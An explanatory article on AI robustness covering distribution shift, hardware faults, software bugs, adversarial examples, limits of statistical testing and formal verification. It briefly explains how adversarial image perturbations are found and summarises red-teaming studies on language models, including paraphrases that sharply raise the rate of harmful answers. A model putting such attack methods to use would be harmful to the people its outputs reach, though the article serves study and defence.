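# How reliably AI systems work under unfamiliar conditions, hardware faults, software bugs and attack, compared across designs for general intelligence

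## Four kinds of failure and the designs compared

In artificial intelligence, robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs, hardware, software or opponents differ from those its developers built and tested it with. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes a system operating "within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". *AI Robustness*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, adds that an agent should keep its goal as well as its capabilities when its environment changes.

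A breast-screening clinic might use a neural network to give each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a score between 0 and 1 for suspected cancer. The clinic then recalls every woman whose score passes a fixed threshold. The network can fail in four different ways, and in each case it may keep producing scores that look normal.

Suppose the clinic buys a new scanner, whose images are slightly sharper than those in the training data. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Part of the danger is underspecification, which Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Training can settle on any of several solutions that score similarly on familiar images but fail differently on unfamiliar ones. A shift can also occur with the same scanner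 if the patients are older or the disease is more common. In the three collections of breast-mass cases used in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD.

A processor in the clinic's server may also compute wrongly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), an account from Facebook, gives the example of a chip that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, with nothing in the error log. A wrong result from hardware that raises no error signal is called silent data corruption. Its causes include temporary disturbances, subtle manufacturing defects and design errors that testing missed, according to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but they do not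 help when the arithmetic unit produces the wrong product. One wrong product among the billions in the classifier may have no noticeable effect on a sum, or it may push a score across the threshold.

The third failure is a bug, a mistake in the software. Many bugs in image classifiers are in the preprocessing code, which turns a camera's or scanner's file into the numbers the network takes as input. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example involving two common image networks. MobileNet takes pixel values from −1 to 1, while DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. If a programmer supplies MobileNet with the range meant for DenseNet, black arrives as 0, which should mean mid-grey. No error message appears, but the picture is washed out and recognition only partly works. Medical files can cause similar bugs. *Towards generalizable Federated Learning in medical imaging* lists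 three header fields that determine whether a program has to invert the pixel values, and a program that ignores them may give the network an image with black and white reversed.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) calls this kind of bug a pre-processing mismatch. Its symptoms resemble those of a new scanner because both give the network unfamiliar numbers. A programmer can fix the bug by correcting the faulty line of code, but there is nothing wrong with the new scanner's images, so the model or its threshold has to change.

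Finally, someone may deliberately alter the image. An adversarial input is one that an opponent chooses to make a system err. For medical images, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) defines the term more narrowly, as a subtle, engineered change that alters the prediction but not the image's content, healthy or diseased. Pasting a false tumour into the scan would therefore not count. Lecture slides from MIT's computing laboratory, CSAIL, show how an attacker finds such a change. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower its error. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same method to adjust the image so that the error rises.

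How well this works depends on the threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker doesn't and may have only the system's answers to work from. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both kinds of attack in three clinical areas and argued that billing fraud gives people in health care a motive. The EU's AI Act also treats attacks separately. The summary in *Article 15*, the European Commission's guide to that article of the Act, lists resilience to "errors, inconsistencies and faults" under one requirement and protection against attacks, including adversarial examples, under another.

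Scaling up a system can expose any of the four kinds of failure, whether the increase is in model size or in the number of chips, users or decisions. For example, a trial on 10,000 mammograms has about a 1% chance of triggering a bug that needs a one-in-a-million combination of settings, while a national programme that reads two million should trigger it about twice. More chips also mean more defective chips. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that in a distributed system, a defective chip in one machine can corrupt computations on others. Whether a larger model is itself more or less fragile is a separate, empirical question.

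### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how a system does on typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how it does on the inputs that are worst for it. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's parameters and "loss" for the size of its error. Ordinary training tries to make the following small:

average-case error = E[ loss(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over images drawn from the training distribution. For the worst case, let δ be a change to the image, and let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows:

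worst-case error = E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The second formula still averages over images, but for each image it counts only the most damaging permitted change. The result therefore depends on which changes Δ contains. It might contain tiny changes to each pixel or small rotations, and a system that withstands one kind may fail on the other.

A high average-case score is little evidence of good worst-case performance, because the damaging inputs can be extremely rare. If an image has a million pixels and an attacker can move each one up or down by one grey level or leave it unchanged, the image has 3 to the power of 1,000,000 variants. A classifier that errs on just one of them fails the worst-case test on that image, although a tester trying variants at random would almost certainly never find the error. A classifier could therefore be right on 99% of ordinary mammograms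 and have a worst-case accuracy of zero. According to the MIT CSAIL slides, such a network's behaviour is consistent with its training objective, which is only a low average error.

The distinction applies to hardware as well. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) estimates a network's average-case and worst-case error for a given "budget of failures" among its parts, and warns that the worst-case criterion is too harsh for ordinary conditions. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose an intermediate standard, which requires a system to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. This standard is sensible for random perturbations but much less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for the exceptions. Gleave and McLean, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, raise the possibility that worst-case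 robustness will keep lagging behind average-case capability, contrary to a common assumption that more capable systems will become robust on their own.

### What it takes to find a failure before deployment

Software engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, builds its taxonomy on these three concepts. *Revisiting the RIPR Model*, by Johnson-Matthews, defines a fault as a static defect in the software, an error as an incorrect internal state that results from the fault, and a failure as externally visible incorrect behaviour. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. A test catches a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the code produces a wrong state, that state carries through to the output, and the tester looks at the part of the output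 that is wrong.

For an AI system, these steps reduce to three requirements. The failure's trigger, the condition needed for a hidden fault to cause a failure, must occur during testing. The failure must change something that the testers measure. The testers must also have an oracle, which is a way to tell that an output is wrong, such as a known answer, a second computation or a human judge.

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) uses a small program to show each condition failing on its own. The program stores a set of items and counts additions to it. The researchers delete the body of one function at a time and check whether the program's tests detect the change.

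- One test compares two empty sets and expects the answer "equal". If the comparison function always returns "equal", the test still passes, because no test ever supplies two unequal sets. The trigger never occurs.
- Another test asks which items two sets share, when they share none. If the program wrongly treats the sets as empty, the answer is still "none". The internal state is wrong and the output is right.
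- A third test adds an item and checks the size of the set. If the counter has stopped working, the evidence is there to read, but the test contains no check on the counter. The oracle is too weak.

The same obstacles apply to the mammogram classifier. Its developers cannot trigger the failure on the new scanner without images from that scanner. Even with those images, they may measure the wrong thing. A common score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures only how well the classifier ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, so a tester who looks only at AUC would miss a shift in the probabilities that preserves the ranking. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes how rescanning microscope slides on another machine can shift the probabilities while largely preserving the ranking, so that a fixed threshold no longer catches the same share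 of cases.

The oracle may be the scarcest of the three. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, though it may give no answer for some inputs. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct; in general no oracle is both. Partial oracles still help. For instance, a tester who does not know the diagnosis can require that a mirror-image mammogram get the same score as the original. Where there isn't even a partial oracle, a human has to judge. In breast screening the human also has to wait, because *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) notes that ideally an image counts as normal only after the woman's next screening. In Britain the next routine invitation comes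 about three years later.

The other failures are difficult to test for different reasons. Errors from a defective chip are easy to check for, since a second chip can repeat the calculation, but hard to reproduce. Mitra and colleagues explain that the same program on the same chip may fail on one run and not on the next, because voltage, temperature and internal state vary. Qiu and colleagues look for preprocessing bugs by running the same images through a reference version of the software and comparing the two step by step, which works if a correct reference is available. With doctored images, the hard part is finding a change that causes an error, since the tester knows the original's label and can easily tell when the output is wrong.

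### The designs

A design is a broad way of building a general AI system. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that safety research usually studies one safety issue in one paradigm, and they list properties that cut across paradigms. Two of these properties separate the designs below fairly well: whether behaviour comes from rules or from data, and whether the system can simulate an action in a model of the world before taking it.

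**Hand-written rules and knowledge bases.** People write down facts and if-then rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. A medical system might have several hundred rules that link symptoms to diseases. If there are not too many rules, a person can read the rule behind any conclusion.

**Trained neural networks.** A neural network is a large set of numerical parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Language models are trained first to predict text, then to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. CSET contrasts these methods with the control theory used in aircraft, which lets engineers guarantee a very low chance of failure.

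**Hybrids** combine a network with a search procedure or with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. In the Go program AlphaGo, a network picks out promising moves and a search looks ahead along them. The search can correct some of the network's mistakes, but it also relies on the network to guide it.

**Formally verified designs** come with a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers have written these proofs for components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. For a general AI system, writing the specification may be as hard as proving that the program meets it.

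**Designs copied from the brain.** The most literal version is whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. Looser versions borrow a principle, such as artificial neurons that communicate in brief spikes as biological ones do. An emulation would presumably have the brain's weaknesses as well as those of the computer running it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

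Theory establishes what must be true if certain assumptions hold. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do, but its assumptions limit where it applies. For example, a theorem about changes of one grey level per pixel does not cover a rotated image, and a theorem about a program usually relies on the chip multiplying correctly.

Experiments can isolate a cause. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained the same algorithm separately on images from Hologic machines, images from General Electric machines, and an equal mix of Hologic, General Electric and Siemens images, then tested each version on four withheld sets. They also trained five more versions on separate Hologic data to learn how much scores vary when the manufacturer stays the same, because a gap between manufacturers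 might otherwise be luck. The experiment cannot show whether a difference comes from the manufacturers' detectors or their image-processing software. Stammel and colleagues get closer to changing one thing at a time by generating an artificial version of a patient's image as another scanner might have produced it, though the comparison is only as good as the generator. Hardware researchers use fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce an error, such as a flipped bit, and observe what happens. This shows the consequences of an error but not how often such errors occur.

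Researchers estimate how often defects occur through fleet observation, which uses the records of a large number of machines in real use. Mitra and colleagues draw on Google's data centres, which are big enough to give stable rates for rare defects. The records contain only detected defects, so the rates of silent corruption are lower bounds. Comparisons between generations of chips are also unreliable, because the older chips have been in service longer and the tests have improved over time. The causes mostly remain unknown. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its detected defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, and its engineers choose interesting ones rather than a random sample.

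A survey collects records or answers from many places to show how much conditions vary. Mackenzie and colleagues asked 35 British medical physics departments for the settings stored in their mammography test images, and 28 replied with data on 498 machines. The data give a good picture of the settings an AI product would have to handle across the country, but they do not measure how well any product performs, and the departments that did not reply may differ from those that did. Surveys of software bugs are incomplete in a similar way, because they count only the bugs that people found and reported.

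A case report describes one incident in detail. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, for example, describes a corruption in a working application at Facebook, including the damage and the debugging. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and often shows how. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted how often the same system worked. A lack of case reports is weak evidence of safety, especially for silent failures, which can go unnoticed and so unreported.

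## What testing can and cannot rule out

A tester who runs a system many times without seeing a failure has learned something about its failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

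(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has seen no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above about 1%.

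The rule also works for hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand machines running in parallel.

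Self-driving cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they are no worse, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those.

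### Attempts to get by with less testing

Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the bugs they have already found. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs, then extends the curve to predict the effect of further repairs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reduce the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held that far.

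The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so further testing brings diminishing returns. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, so the programmers need another long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't.

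Redundancy does not remove the difficulty of testing for very rare failures. Three teams can write separate versions of a program, and the system can take a majority vote. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in several billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can show independence at such rates without observing the joint failures. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts.

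Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the system will last a million must be almost that confident before testing begins.

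Both papers leave some room for testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives one input a day could in theory meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are reliable. They also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and that their earlier paper is often misread as setting a fixed number.

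### Safety integrity levels and AI

Industrial safety standards set stricter targets for systems whose failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that operates only on demand, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate failure rates from one in ten uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. Aviation uses a separate scale, from one failure per thousand hours to one per billion. Lohn warns against treating the levels as only failure rates, because the standards also prescribe how engineers should design and check a system.

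Even with five guesses for each photograph in the ImageNet collection, the best image classifiers of 2020 missed the right answer more than 1% of the time. That error rate is good enough only for the lowest on-demand level. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make less than one error per thousand hours, the most lenient aviation target. By the rule of three, confirming that accuracy would take about 108 million test images without an error, and the labels on those images would have to be almost perfect too.

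This is a harsh standard for a single component, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. Lohn notes that the levels apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts. In the car industry, two components at the second-lowest level can together count as the highest if they are independent. Independence is doubtful for two neural networks trained on similar data, for the same reason it was doubtful for Knight and Leveson's programs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

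### When use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. A distribution shift breaks that assumption, and a theorem published by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2010, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, shows how much can then go wrong. For a classifier h chosen from some family of classifiers, such as all networks of a given shape:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + distance + best joint error

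The error on old data is what ordinary testing measures.

The distance is the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, in how often the two disagree on the old data versus the new data. Estimating it requires no labels, so a clinic could compare images from its old and new scanners before any diagnoses were available.

The best joint error is the lowest total error on the old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is small if one classifier could handle both scanners well, and large if the same image should be labelled differently in the two settings, for example because the hospitals define a positive case differently. Measuring it requires labels for the new data, which developers often don't have before deployment.

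If the mammogram classifier has an error of 2% on old images, the distance is 10% and the best joint error is 3%, its error on new images is at most 15%. The true error may be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case. However, the bound is of little use for showing that a system is extremely reliable. If a system makes one error per billion on its test data and the distance is only 0.001, the bound guarantees no better than about one error per thousand.

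Suppose a system works except under one condition, where it always fails, and that condition comes up once per million tests but once per thousand real uses. The condition has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100,000 tests. If it doesn't occur, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 3 in 100,000, which is at most 300 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. The real number is 10,000 a day. The arithmetic is correct, and running ten times as many tests would still leave a 37% chance of missing the condition. If the family also contains a classifier that handles the condition correctly, the theorem accounts for the real failure rate exactly, because the old error of 0.000001 and the distance of 0.000999 add up to one in a thousand.

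### Prior evidence and restricted use

One reply is that engineers judge a system not only by its test results but also by who built it, how they built it, and how similar systems have performed. Strigini and others have developed conservative Bayesian methods that use this knowledge without overstating it. The assessor commits to one or two beliefs that the evidence supports and, in the calculation, assumes the worst about everything else.

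Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below one per billion hours, and is already 90% sure that the program has no faults that could ever cause a failure. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief all falls on failure rates just above the target, where a failure-free test is least informative. The assessor then needs about 750 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 2.9 billion.

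The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the belief that the program is perfect, and that belief needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in every one of n past projects. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence would take eight comparable successes, each confirmed somehow. For a small program, a mathematical proof may supply better grounds. A neural network that misclassifies 1% of familiar images is known to be imperfect, so this version of the method does not apply to it.

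It is more practical to restrict where a system may operate. Lohn suggests confining self-driving cars to sunny, dry places, which keeps real use closer to the tests. Designers can also avoid relying too heavily on any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from other protections.

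Restrictions are less effective against conditions nobody has thought of. A detector for unfamiliar inputs can help with some of these. If it caught 99% of the dangerous cases in the example above, daily failures would fall from 10,000 to 100. The system would still need something safe to do when the detector flagged an input, and Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger.

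### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also make rare failures happen more often and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it to harmful answers from language models. They alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that is 100 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of an answer.

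With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. Another of their experiments, which put 313 harmful requests to five models, shows why such a method is needed. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

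Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% after a paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when the public phrases the same request differently. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that judge can be wrong.

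Another approach breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Each step starts its search from the prompts that got furthest in the previous step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this method to find prompts that cause runaway or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution that they constructed mathematically, and they state that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The same caution applies to a driving simulator, where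 a condition that the simulator never generates has zero probability and no search can find it.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in an evaluation at all. Their starting point is that a query which produces a safe answer still has some probability, p, of producing a bad one. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that scores this far out often follow a simple pattern:

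log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Here Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query's score in a much larger set.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of future problems, but much too imprecise to certify a very low failure rate. The experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. The researchers also assumed that queries in evaluation and real use come from the same distribution.

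Work in 2026 has addressed some of these limits. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence, and accurately predicted the worst risks in a set of unseen paraphrases. But the unseen set was a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, so this was a much shorter extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their worst scores are easier to forecast. It also notes that a forecast may still go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set. The condition in the earlier example, met once per million tests, is an input of this kind.

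OpenAI tries to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting the undesirable responses. Using past conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations across four models, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real usage data. The forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half.

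This is stronger evidence about shift than a test on artificial prompts, because OpenAI checked its predictions against what users encountered. But the conversations are still a sample of past use, and the rule of three still applies. If one model replayed all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be about one in 430,000, or 23 failures a day at 10 million uses. Independent checks are difficult because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see the private conversations the method depends on.

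## What mathematical proof can guarantee

A proof can rule out failures too rare for any test to reveal, but only for the property proved and only if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved limited properties of neural networks and much more comprehensive properties of conventional software.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn an ordinary image classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under any small enough change to the image. The method adds random noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on the noisy image, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The system then returns the most common answer.

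A small change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger than the change. The noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image overlap heavily, so the network cannot treat the two groups very differently. The guarantee takes the form of a radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. No change smaller than R can alter the majority answer.

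Suppose σ is 0.5 and the mammogram classifier classifies 90% of the noisy copies as malignant and 10% as benign. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 0.64 could move one pixel by 163 of the 255 grey levels, 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each, or a million pixels by only a sixth of a level each. This certificate would therefore not cover the attacker in the earlier example, who could move every pixel by one level.

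Cohen and colleagues prove the result for two classes by finding the worst network that would still classify 90% of the noisy copies as malignant. This network has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's change, and all its "benign" answers lie in the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the image a distance d in that direction, the malignant share falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. At a distance of 0.32 the share is 74%, and at 0.64 it is 50% and the vote is tied. Every other network with the same 90% share does at least as well. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because this worst network fails just beyond 0.64.

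The proof assumes nothing about how the network works, so the method can be used on networks of any size. By 2019, exact methods, which determine whether any damaging change exists within a given radius, had handled only networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes).

The vote shares are impossible to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was wrong. The guarantee is therefore partly statistical, but because the tester generates the noise, it avoids the main weakness of ordinary testing, which is that the samples may come from the wrong distribution.

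On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of images, and the best for a radius of 3 on 12%. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which also hides detail, so accuracy on unaltered images was lower for the second classifier (44%) than for the first (67%).

The certificate does not cover other kinds of change, such as a rotation or a new scanner. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape in advance.

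A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If the network calls a malignant mass benign in 90% of the noisy copies, the formula gives the same radius of 0.64, which guarantees that no change within that radius will correct the mistake. Each certificate applies to a single image, so it guarantees nothing about the next patient's. A certificate is still stronger evidence than a defence's record against known attacks, since many defences without a proof later failed against better attackers.

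### The seL4 kernel

Proofs about conventional software can guarantee more, because programmers can often write down exactly what a program should do. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of an operating-system kernel matches its specification. The kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every other program on the machine.

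The proof links three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of the effect of each request a program can make, a more detailed specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification permits, and that the detailed specification permits only what the abstract one permits. A computer program called Isabelle checked every step.

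Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. For example, each backward link in a list must point to the correct item. An unrelated operation could break such a link by accident, so the team had to prove each of the more than 150 invariants for the whole kernel.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof left out the code that starts the machine, so the verified part is 7,500 lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work.

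Before verification of the C code began, student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another processor had found 16 bugs in it. Verification found another 144. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole. A determined test campaign would probably have found more than 16, but the result still suggests that ordinary testing misses simple mistakes as well as subtle ones.

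If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified seL4 kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory (a buffer overflow). The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption on two processor families by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A chip that computes wrongly can still break the guarantee. The seL4 developers still test the kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

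A mistake in the specification would also remain despite the proof. Klein and colleagues concede this but point out that the abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily.

### Where verified systems still fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and files, and checked for bugs already known from similar software.

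"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but Chapar sent messages in a way that allowed them to get lost or arrive twice, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old.

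Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause IronFleet's tools to accept incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, allowed the system to carry out the same request twice.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed other bugs. But the proofs seem to have removed the kind of bug they addressed, since the researchers found many protocol bugs when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems. The remaining bugs were in connecting code, specifications and scripts that came to only a few hundred lines per system, and a testing toolkit the researchers built for those parts could detect 13 of the 16.

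### Proofs written by AI

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). AI agents took over much of that work in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the cost of renting computers.

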